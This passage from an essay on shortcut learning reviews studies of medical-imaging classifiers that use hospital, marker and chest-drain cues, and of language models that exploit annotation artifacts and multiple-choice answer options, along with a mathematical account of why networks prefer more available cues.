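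So the story is evidence about explanations, and it provides almost no evidence about how often networks go wrong by accident. The same paper has a better example of an accident, which involves a well-known collection of online posts about Christianity and atheism. A classifier correctly labelled 94.0% of the held-out posts but only 57.3% of new web pages on the same subjects, because the posts contained giveaways such as their authors' names. After people removed many of the words that would not generalize, the scores were 88.6% and 69.0%. Removing these cues corrected much of the fault, but clearly not all of it.

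### What knowing the hospital is worth

A patient's hospital can be a cue to disease because some hospitals see far sicker patients than others. Researchers usually score medical classifiers by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

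Suppose hospital A supplies 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 300 show pneumonia, and hospital B supplies 3,000, of which 30 do. A rule that ignores the lungs gives every X-ray from A one high score and every X-ray from B one low score. If $a$ is the share of all sick patients who come from A, and $b$ the share of all healthy patients who do, the rule earns

$$\text{AUC}=\tfrac12\,(1+a-b).$$

Here $a=300/330\approx0.91$ and $b=700/3670\approx0.19$, so the AUC is about 0.86. Many people would consider a medical test with that AUC useful. Within either hospital, every patient has the same score, so the rule does no better than chance and its AUC is 0.5. The AUC would also be 0.5 on the whole collection if both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, because $a$ and $b$ would then be equal.

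*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. Sorting the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861.

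Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell which hospital a picture came from, and it was right about more than 99.9% of the pictures from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It made heavy use of the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side, but cropping them out would have left plenty of other clues. When the researchers divided NIH pictures into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The likely causes are small differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their pictures.

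A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. But it scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone, so it did about as well in Indiana as at the two hospitals it was trained on. The combined score was inflated because the network could rank patients from two such different hospitals partly by recognizing which hospital they were in.

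These results fit the idea that the network used the hospital as a cue, which Zech and colleagues tested directly in a further experiment. They assembled collections of 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals, keeping the overall rate of pneumonia the same and changing only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The third column below gives the formula's result for each collection.

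| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC from knowing the hospital alone | Network's AUC at the two hospitals | Network's AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did at the two training hospitals and the worse it tended to do in Indiana. Removing this correlation closed the gap, even though the images still contained every trace of the hospital they came from. The figures in the Indiana column are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia, but the pattern at the training hospitals is clear.

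Balancing the data from two hospitals removes only the cues that someone thought to balance. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors. The wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers and had pneumonia rates of 41.1% and 32.8%. Zech and colleagues learned about the scanners only when they later looked through the images by hand. A network built for one hospital could therefore use the same kind of shortcut.

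### When the source is the label

During the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays and reported excellent results. They often took all their positive images from one source and all the negative ones from another. Any difference between the sources then predicts the label perfectly. In the formula, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, so knowing the source gives an AUC of 1.

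DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system. Their positive examples were 408 X-rays that other researchers had collected from published papers and websites, and their negative examples were the 112,120 NIH X-rays. The networks did very well on held-out X-rays from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. Simpler networks did no better. The gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, so a change in what the label meant does not explain it.

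To find out which cues mattered, they used saliency maps and then altered the X-rays. The maps often highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the picture and the position of the shoulders. They also swapped the markers between one COVID-positive patient's X-ray and one COVID-negative patient's. The predicted odds that the negative patient had COVID-19 rose about a million-fold, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. A change that large is hard to dismiss, but one pair can't show how much the markers mattered on average.

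Better-matched sources did not solve the problem. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second set of networks on positive and negative pictures from the same region of Spain, published by the same research team, and their performance again fell sharply in new hospitals. A defender of the data-fault view can fairly reply that the match was still poor, because the negative pictures came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, over different periods. But these data were already better than most, so a good enough match would be hard to achieve in practice.

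In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux tried cropping instead, using one network to isolate the lungs and another to classify them. The second network responded to areas that radiologists also consider important, yet Bassi and Attux still found signs of bias from the choice of datasets. This may be because nearly any part of an X-ray, including the lungs, can reveal its source, as Zech and colleagues' results for 49 regions suggest.

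When every positive picture in a collection comes from one source, markers, edges and image sharpness all predict the label, and removing one does not affect the others. A network that turns to a new odd cue after the old one is removed is therefore still using a cue that the training data rewarded. The Dreyfus view seems to predict this switching too, but the switching would support that view only if the network preferred a strange cue that the data did not reward, and none of these experiments shows that.

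Developers can also search a dataset for shortcuts before training on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one suspected cue. If such a network can separate the positive pictures from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found giveaway differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, and none in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three supplied the positive Spanish pictures in DeGrave and colleagues' experiment, so a collection that passes these tests may not be safe to combine with every other collection. The designer's dilemma applies here too, since a detector finds only the kind of cue its builder had in mind. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes automatic checks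 for large collections, and it too passes doubtful pictures to people for review.

### A shortcut that works in every hospital

DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If men were more often positive at both, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still pass a test at the new hospital, so the standard check of testing somewhere else would miss the fault.

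Chest drains are a clear example of a cue that carries over from one hospital to another. In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around a lung, and the lung may collapse. Doctors treat it by inserting a tube, called a drain, to let the air out. X-rays taken after treatment often show the tube, which is much easier to see than the air. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a network trained on the NIH X-rays, in which 80% of the pneumothorax test cases already had a drain. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. Patients without a drain most need a diagnosis, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

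Those figures don't fully isolate the drain's effect, because treated cases might also be easier to recognize for other reasons. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides stronger evidence of that effect. Across two collections, networks were more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was present, even in pictures labelled as having none.

The drain is a problem for both replies to the Dreyfus brothers. Hospitals everywhere treat the condition this way, so the cue is not peculiar to one collection, and Zech and colleagues point out that a network could use such a cue, generalize well and still be of little clinical use. The drain is truly predictive, as the real-cue view holds, but it shows only that a doctor has already made the diagnosis. The data-fault view fits the case only if it counts as a fault in the data that the label "pneumothorax" covered both treated and untreated patients.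 In Oakden-Rayner's study, a radiologist had to notice the pattern among the errors and then label every drain by hand.

Automatic methods can do some of this work. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a program to group the pneumothorax images by the network's internal responses. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in a group with many errors and in 84% of those in a group with few. The same method found little in a collection of bone X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that grouping by internal responses may miss the property that causes the errors, because training encourages networks to discard irrelevant variation. Sorting patients by hospital records doesn't help either if the cause is a subtle property of the image that nobody recorded.

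A good average can also hide failures in newer medical systems that take both images and text. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that performance collapses on particular findings in a group of models that includes general-purpose and medically adapted systems. The main result also held on images in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax, so unreliable labels are not the whole explanation. A shortcut would produce this kind of collapse, but so would never having learned to recognize the condition. The drain experiment remains stronger evidence of a shortcut because it identifies the cue.

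### Recorded race in X-rays

In every case so far, people could see the cue once somebody pointed it out, or could at least name its likely source. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, reported a case where nobody could do either. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from several kinds of medical image. Radiologists know of no sign of race in such images, yet the networks had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays and still performed well on images from other hospitals.

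The researchers tested whether traits that might differ between groups could explain this. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the distribution of diseases and the density of breast tissue each reached 0.61. The information also didn't seem to be in one place. Networks could still recognize race from different parts of the body. They could also do so after filters had removed much of the coarse or fine detail, sometimes so much that people could hardly tell the image was an X-ray.

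This rules out some simple explanations, but it doesn't show that the networks had found something in the body. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, Lotter (2024) proposed that the networks rely partly on how hospitals take and process the images. He found that technical properties such as the field of view influenced predictions of race, and that the predictions partly reflected differences in how patients of different groups were recorded in the original collections. If hospitals in several places share those practices, the cue, like the chest drain, would survive a test at a new hospital. Lotter's explanation is partial, and the rest of the signal still has no agreed source.

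A network that can recognize race doesn't necessarily use it to diagnose. It could learn to do so if the rate of a disease, or how often the disease was recorded, differed between racial groups in the training data, as the pneumonia rate differed between Mount Sinai and the NIH. Nobody can crop out the cue, because it is spread over the whole picture and people can't see it. Researchers can still balance the disease rates between groups if race is recorded, and balancing was the remedy that worked for hospitals. But someone has to suspect race first, and this remedy can't be used for a cue that is both invisible and unrecorded.

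## Annotation artifacts: do language models answer without understanding the question?

An annotation artifact is a pattern that the people who wrote or labelled a dataset left in it by accident, and that gives away the label. In text datasets, the cue is often an ordinary word. In 2018 and 2019, researchers showed that much of neural networks' apparent skill at drawing conclusions from sentences came from such artifacts. Today's language models are far larger and learn from far more text, and the evidence about them is more mixed.

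### Clues in the hypotheses

In natural language inference, a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (makes it true), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The Stanford Natural Language Inference collection (SNLI) contains about 550,000 such pairs. To create it, researchers showed paid online workers a photograph's caption and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true.

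*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reported that the workers had found quick ways to write each kind of sentence. For a true sentence, they often made the caption vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For a neutral one, they added an adjective or a purpose, such as saying that a woman selling bamboo sticks was doing it to provide for her family. For a false one, they used "no" or "nobody", or said that someone was asleep, which rules out almost any activity in a photograph. The word "cat" was also a sign of a false sentence, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. They included an example about two dogs running through a field, with "animals outdoors" in the true sentence and puppies running "to catch a stick" in the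 neutral one.

Gururangan and colleagues tested how much these habits revealed about the correct label by training a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right 67.0% of the time on SNLI, although without the premise it should have done little better than always choosing the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time. On MultiNLI, a later collection with premises from sources including fiction, letters and telephone calls, it was right 53.9% of the time, compared with 35.4% for the most common label.

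Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a neural network and ten collections. Their network scored 69.0% on SNLI and did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten. On one of these six it scored 86.6%, while the best published system, which could read both the premise and the hypothesis, had scored 80.6%. Some cues involved more than single words. In one collection, a program had made some of the hypotheses by swapping words, which left many ungrammatical, and the network seems to have treated bad grammar as a sign that the premise did not entail the hypothesis.

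Some of this success came from knowledge rather than accidents. One collection asked whether the participants in an event were sentient. The network correctly guessed that experts were and that a campaign was not, which anyone could do without reading the premise. Vague sentences are similar because a sentence that claims less is more likely to be true of any given photograph. The real-cue view partly fits these examples, since the cues are truly predictive, but people know and use them too.

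### Measuring what a word gives away

Gururangan and colleagues found the tell-tale words with pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It compares how often a word $w$ and a label $c$ occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

$$\text{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}.$$

Suppose a hypothetical collection has 90,000 hypotheses, 30,000 for each label, and "sleeping" occurs in 3,000 of them, 2,700 of which are contradictions. Then $p(w,c)$ is 2,700/90,000, or 0.03. If the word and the label were unrelated, we would expect it to be $\tfrac{1}{30}\times\tfrac13$, or about 0.011. The ratio is 2.7, so the PMI is its natural logarithm, 0.99. A word that occurs equally often with every label has a PMI of 0, and a word that occurs only in contradictions has the highest possible value here, $\log 3\approx1.10$.

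A word that occurs only once in the whole collection always reaches that maximum, so rare words would fill the list. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count before calculating the scores. This lowers the score of "sleeping" only slightly, to about 0.93 if its other 300 uses are evenly split, but reduces the score of a word that occurs once to almost 0.

Even the strongest clues in SNLI are fairly rare. "Nobody" occurs in 0.1% of the contradictions and "sleeping" in 3.2%. The classifier must therefore have combined many weak clues to reach 67% accuracy. Sentence length is also a clue. Neutral hypotheses tend to be long and entailed ones short, perhaps because workers often wrote entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the caption.

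The hypothesis-only scores show that a network could use these clues, but not that networks which read both sentences did. Gururangan and colleagues looked for signs of this by dividing the SNLI test pairs into those their hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly and those it got wrong. The best of three networks that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The researchers concluded that such networks rely heavily on artifacts. The gap suggests some reliance, but 72.7% is also good evidence that the network used the premise. The clues in the second group mostly point to a wrong label, so a network that used only the clues would probably have done worse than guessing.

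It is also hard to remove artifacts from a finished dataset. If someone deletes every contradiction containing "no", the remaining hypotheses with that word will all be neutral or entailed, and a network can learn that pattern instead. Gururangan and colleagues recommend balancing the clues across the labels, which also worked for the two hospitals with different rates of pneumonia.

### Three rules about overlapping words

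The best-known test of whether a network uses such a shortcut is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that networks trained on MultiNLI followed three rules, all of which predict entailment when the hypothesis reuses words from the premise. To test this, they generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates, with each rule giving the right answer for only half of its pairs. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing would be right half the time.

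McCoy and colleagues tested several networks, including BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT had learned from a large amount of text, partly by filling in missing words, before they trained it further on MultiNLI. It scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test. The table shows its accuracy on HANS.

| The premise entails any hypothesis that... | Example where the rule fails | Pairs where the rule holds | Pairs where the rule fails |
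|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| is an unbroken string of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

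BERT answered "entailment" to nearly everything. It was wrong every time the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, for example by changing "the senators mentioned the artist" to "the artist mentioned the senators".

People found HANS hard too, but made different mistakes. Online workers who had passed simple control questions scored 76% on average, and three linguists scored 97%. The workers did about equally well whether the correct answer was entailment (75%) or non-entailment (77%), so they were probably not following the overlap rules.

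Training on MultiNLI did little to steer BERT away from these rules. Among the dataset's 392,702 training pairs, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 in which the first rule gives the right answer and 261 in which it gives the wrong one, so the rule is right 89% of the time when it applies. Many of the 261 exceptions have a "not" in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a network could handle them with a separate rule about negation and keep the rule about overlap. Similarly, in the collection with 25 cows on sand, a network could memorize the exceptions and keep relying on the ground.

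McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, and BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100% in all six groups. The new pairs used the same templates as the test, so BERT might only have memorized the templates. To check this, the researchers retrained BERT several times, leaving out different kinds of sentence pair each time. It did well on some of the missing kinds, but not on passive sentences. When the added passives were all entailed, BERT got every non-entailed passive in the test wrong, and when they were all non-entailed, it got every entailed one wrong. It had apparently learned to give passive sentences whichever label they had in training.

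The new pairs had made the passive a perfect cue, so a switch to another odd cue doesn't favour the Dreyfus view over the data-fault view. The same was true of the COVID-19 X-rays. In a test on quite different sentences, which compared things such as cats and dogs, the added training raised BERT's accuracy on the short non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73%, but on the long ones only from 26% to 33%.

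BERT still fails HANS when trained in the original way. *UNMASK* (2026) reports accuracies of 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the pairs where the three rules fail, though the first figure varied widely between copies of the network. Training methods designed to discourage shortcuts helped, but the best of those that kept BERT's accuracy on entailed pairs raised the figures only to 55.5%, 19.3% and 34.7%. These methods therefore worked much less well than training on many examples that contradict the shortcuts.

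### An argument test that fell to chance

Another test, the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, seemed to require real understanding of arguments. The argument "It is raining, so you should take an umbrella" depends on an unstated assumption, called a warrant, such as "it is bad to get wet". In the test, a program reads a reason and a claim and chooses between the correct warrant and an alternative that would support the opposite claim, such as "it is good to get wet". Early neural networks did no better than guessing on the test items. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the test, presented this as a sign that looking at words and phrases was not enough to solve it.

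Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found that BERT's best run scored 77%, close to the 80% average for people untrained in the task. But when they trained BERT on the warrants alone, without any argument to match them to, its best run still scored 71%.

The most useful clue Niven and Kao found was the word "not". In 64% of the items it occurred in only one of the two warrants, and in those items the warrant with "not" was correct 61% of the time. A rule that picked the warrant with "not" and otherwise guessed would be right about 57% of the time over the whole collection, and only about 52% on the test items. That is too low to explain BERT's score of 71%, so BERT must have used other clues as well. Niven and Kao mention common words such as "is", "do" and "are".

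Their stronger evidence comes from a new version of the test, which keeps every original item and adds a copy with the opposite claim, so that the other warrant is correct. If the claim is that you should *not* take an umbrella, the correct warrant is that it is good to get wet. A program that ignores the claim will choose the same warrant in both items and get one of them wrong, so clues in the warrants alone no longer help. BERT averaged 50% on the new test, and its best run reached 53%.

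Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. This is a fair description of the network they tested, but that network had only 1,210 training examples, so the result is little evidence of what BERT could have learned from more. Training on items with opposite claims removed one set of clues from the data. Niven and Kao note that this raised BERT's score above chance, but only because BERT then used other clues, which depended on combinations of claims and warrants.

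### Answering multiple-choice questions without the question

These results come from older networks, but *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) still found signs of shortcut learning in large language models, mainly in natural language inference. Showing the models a few worked examples did not prevent this, though the paper suggests that step-by-step reasoning might help.

Researchers now mostly test language models with multiple-choice questions, so the modern counterpart of a hypothesis-only test is to show a model the answer options without the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model reached 51% accuracy on MMMU Pro, a collection of questions about images, without seeing the image or the question. Guessing among the ten options would be right about 10% of the time.

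A model that picks the right answer from the options alone isn't obviously cheating. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of four options, a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, which avoids the question. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling, because the other three are hard to dispose of, and choose the can for that reason. This second method uses much of the knowledge that the question was meant to test.

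Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tried to find out which method models use. They gave 12 language models 1,000 multiple-choice items from each of three collections, both with the question and with only the answer options. All 12 did well above chance from the options alone. GPT-5 got 55.7% of a set of school science items right this way, where guessing would get about a quarter. Writing out their reasoning before answering significantly improved the models' scores in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and collection when they could see the question, but in only 15 when they could not.

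Balepur and colleagues read 180 of these written traces, from versions of Gemini, Claude and Qwen. Some of the reasoning was shallow, as when one model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out options that were false statements, or tried to work out the missing question. On school science items, their guesses at the question had the same meaning as the original 83% of the time when they then answered correctly, and 9% of the time when they answered incorrectly. Shallow reasoning was more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

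A written reasoning trace may not describe how a model reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues ran several checks, such as whether the traces mentioned obvious planted clues, and the traces passed. They still treat the traces as tentative evidence, which seems right. Some of the models may also have seen the questions during training, in which case they would partly be remembering a question when they appeared to guess it.

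Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, treat this ability to reconstruct a question from its options as a sign of memorization. They tested 14 recent models on medical questions, many of them from licensing and entrance exams. The strongest models could reconstruct about one question in four. Yet their accuracy held up on the questions they couldn't reconstruct, so memorizing particular questions probably doesn't explain most of their success. Nananukul and Kejriwal accept that a model might also infer a question from distinctive options, as Balepur and colleagues think it often does.

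The same study also showed the models the question without the options. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the two models built for medicine lost the most. The drop shows how much the options help, but it is a poor measure of shortcuts, because doctors would also find it easier to recognize a diagnosis in a list than to produce it unaided. A free answer can also be medically reasonable without matching the answer key.

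One older failure seems to have gone, at least on these tests. BERT's best score on the argument test was only six points higher with the argument than without it. The models that Balepur and colleagues tested scored much higher with the question than without it, on both school and college questions. On a graduate-level collection, GPT-5 Mini and two other models scored about the same with or without the question when they answered immediately, which might mean that they were relying on the options. The gap became noticeably wider when they reasoned first.

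### Familiar wording and familiar sentences

A model may also depend on a question's exact wording, which removing the question can't test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on questions reworded either as simple paraphrases or to refer to things indirectly. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the original questions to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Qwen3-235B, the most accurate model on the original questions, lost 14.6 points, as did Llama-3.3-70B, but GPT-4o lost nothing. Part of the drop may reflect harder questions, since an indirect reference takes an extra step to work out, but this explains the drop on the paraphrases less well.

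A model may also associate a sentence structure with a topic. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The second question is nonsense, but it has the same sequence of adverb, verb, name and verb.

In a controlled test, Shaib and colleagues trained three sizes of an open model, OLMo-2, on facts in which each topic had its own sentence pattern. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the facts correctly when the pattern matched the topic, but only 40% when the pattern came from another topic. Replacing key words with their opposites while keeping the matching pattern barely changed the score (93%). Replacing them with random words lowered it to 13%, so the nonsense question about Paris is not typical of this experiment. The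 results show that a language model can come to depend on sentence patterns when its training data tie each pattern to one topic. This supports the view that the fault lies in the data, and the researchers therefore recommend more varied sentences within each topic.

Their evidence about models already in use is weaker. GPT-4o's accuracy at judging whether short messages were positive or negative fell from 69% with patterns they classed as familiar to 36% with others. But they classed a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with that exact wording. A model that was merely unreliable would also tend to do worse on the other patterns, so the method itself produces some of the drop. They also don't know whether GPT-4o was trained on these data, and they did not test reasoning models.

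### What people do with the same clues

Annotation artifacts are among the best examples for the view that the data is at fault, because people introduced them and researchers can often explain how. Adding many counterexamples to the training data also removed most of BERT's dependence on overlapping words, at least for the kinds of sentence in those counterexamples.

The Dreyfus brothers could reply that a person who knows English would never take "sleeping" to mean "false", however often the two occurred together. This is true, but the early networks did not know English. A person given the SNLI pairs in an unfamiliar language and script, with the three labels replaced by numbers and no instructions, would probably also learn that the symbol for "nobody" goes with the third label, and might never discover that the labels had anything to do with truth.

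BERT is a better example for the Dreyfus view because it had learned a good deal about English before it saw MultiNLI. McCoy and colleagues point to earlier tests in which it matched verbs with their subjects, which requires at least some ability to tell a subject from an object. Yet when the subject and object of a sentence were swapped, BERT treated the new sentence as following from the original. McCoy and colleagues think that BERT had the relevant grammar but that MultiNLI did not make clear how to apply it to inference. The people who took the same test didn't need thousands of examples to see that it matters who did what to whom.

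This supports the weak Dreyfus claim, that a network can group sentences in ways people would not. It gives little support to the middle claim, that only a network built like a brain would avoid this, because changing the data without changing BERT's design changed its answers. The comparison was also uneven, since the people were told what to judge and BERT had only labelled pairs. Current language models can receive instructions in words, so comparing them with people is somewhat fairer.

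People also take shortcuts with language. The workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses took one when they added "not" to a caption instead of thinking of a subtler contradiction. Students take them in exams, and Balepur and colleagues compare their models to students who use partial knowledge to make an informed guess. But a student who picks the odd one out usually knows they are guessing, and will ignore the clue if they know the answer. BERT followed the overlap rules even when the premise plainly gave a different answer.

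It is harder to tell from options-only tests whether a current model is more like the student or more like BERT. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* acknowledges that a model that can answer from the options alone might not do so when it also has the question. A better test would keep the question and make the clue point to a wrong option, much as HANS did with overlapping words.

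## When the data allow several rules, which one does a network learn?

If every cow in a training set stands on grass, a network can classify the images correctly by the cow's shape or by the grass. Which cue it learns depends on the network and its training procedure. The data-fault view makes no prediction here, but the Dreyfus view predicts that a network that is unlike a brain will often learn a cue that people would not use.

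### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a cue. Its predictivity is how often the cue alone gives the right label. Its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In their artificial datasets each cue has a hidden value $z$, whose sign points to one of two classes, so its predictivity is

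$$\rho=\Pr\big(y=\operatorname{sign}(z)\big).$$

The researchers make a cue more available by multiplying its strength before mixing it into the input, which is like enlarging or repeating an object in a picture. They make it less available by passing it through layers of random nonlinear calculation, which the network then has to undo. Neither change affects how well the cue predicts the label, so availability would make no difference to a learner that selected cues on that basis alone.

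### Two perfect cues of unequal strength

Simple algebra shows why a network might use a cue that people would not. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let every input contain two cues, $x_1=3y$ and $x_2=y$. Each cue determines the label, but $x_1$ is three times as large. A linear model multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results, so its output on every training example is $y(3w_1+w_2)$. This output equals the label whenever $3w_1+w_2=1$, which is true for infinitely many pairs of weights.

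Gradient descent, the standard way of training, moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. If the loss is half the squared error, a step of size $\eta$ changes the weights as follows, where $r$ is the remaining error:

$$w_1\leftarrow w_1+3\eta r,\qquad w_2\leftarrow w_2+\eta r,\qquad r=1-3w_1-w_2.$$

The strong cue's weight always moves three times as far as the weak cue's, so if both start at zero, $w_1=3w_2$ throughout training. The error disappears when $9w_2+w_2=1$, which gives $w_2=0.1$ and $w_1=0.3$. The strong cue then supplies $3\times0.3=0.9$ of the output and the weak cue 0.1. The ratio is nine to one because a cue's strength affects how fast its weight grows and is also multiplied by that weight in the output.

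Now suppose the strong cue points to $+1$ and the weak cue to $-1$. The table shows four pairs of weights that fit the training data equally well.

| Weights on the strong and weak cue | Sum of squared weights | Output when the cues conflict | Cue followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.8 | Strong |
| 0.33 and 0 | 0.11 | 1.0 | Strong |
| 0.1 and 0.7 | 0.50 | −0.4 | Weak |
| 0 and 1 | 1.00 | −1.0 | Weak |

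Gradient descent that starts from zero weights finds the smallest weights that fit the data, although the loss function has no term that favors small weights. This is an inductive bias that comes from the optimizer and its starting point.

Hermann and colleagues nevertheless found that linear models were nearly unbiased. The two results are compatible because the cues Hermann and colleagues used were noisy. If each cue is sometimes wrong, the cues sometimes disagree in the training data, and those disagreements determine how much each should count. Tripling a cue's strength then cuts its best weight to a third, so its share of the output stays the same. In the example above, the cues never disagree, so the data don't determine the weights, and the weights the model learns depend on the cues' strength.

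Availability influenced nonlinear networks even when the data determined the best rule. Hermann and colleagues compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, since some reliance on a noisy cue is justified. One hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to make a network rely too much on the more available cue, and deeper networks did so even more. When both cues had a predictivity of 0.9, networks preferred the more available one. They still gave too much weight to a cue with a predictivity of only 0.85 when the researchers made it 64 times as strong as the other cue.

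They also derived a formula for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Under this formula, the network responds more to the cue with the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the cue's strength and $\mu$ is the distance of its class average from zero, in units of its spread. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to a $\mu$ of about 1.28, and 0.85 to about 1.04, so the network should respond more to the less predictive cue once that cue is about 1.24 times as strong as the other. Because the formula rests on several approximations, and the difference first appears in the ninth derivative of their measure of sensitivity, it is better evidence for which cue the network prefers than for how strongly it prefers it.

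### When the easiest cue wins

Experiments with images gave similar results. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, relied more on the shape that covered more pixels, as Wolff and Wolff's networks had. It did so even when the larger shape's colour predicted the class less reliably. With photographs of birds pasted onto land or water, networks relied on the background more than was justified by how well it predicted the class. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made them better at recognizing birds on misleading backgrounds.

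This reasoning risks being circular. Hermann and colleagues infer that the background is more available partly from networks' overuse of it, so availability can't then explain the overuse. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, avoid this by measuring how easy a cue is to extract before the network has been trained. They fed pictures to a network with random weights and trained a simple linear classifier to read the colour, shape or texture of the pictured object from the network's internal responses. Colour was the easiest to read, then shape, then texture.

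They then trained networks on pictures in which two of these cues always predicted the label together. The order was the same in the trained networks, which represented colour more clearly than shape, and shape more clearly than texture. Sometimes the neglected cue became harder to read than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly. Tsoy and Konstantinov found a similar loss in networks that learned to use a digit in the corner of a picture. The early layers contributed mainly by picking up the shortcut, and the later layers mainly by losing the cues that would have worked on clean pictures.

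The preference for shape over texture is the opposite of the texture bias reported in 2018. The pictures were artificial and the textures fine-grained, so the order of preference probably doesn't carry over to photographs of animals. Hermann and Lampinen also measured what the networks represented, which may differ from how a network would answer if shape and texture conflicted.

A separate test without pictures did measure which cue the network used. The inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each string held an easy cue, which a single linear layer could extract, and the other half a hard one, which required combining digits nonlinearly. The hard cue was right 90% of the time. The network was able to learn it, since it used the hard cue when the easy one was a poor guide. But it already preferred the easy cue when that cue was right only 80% of the time.

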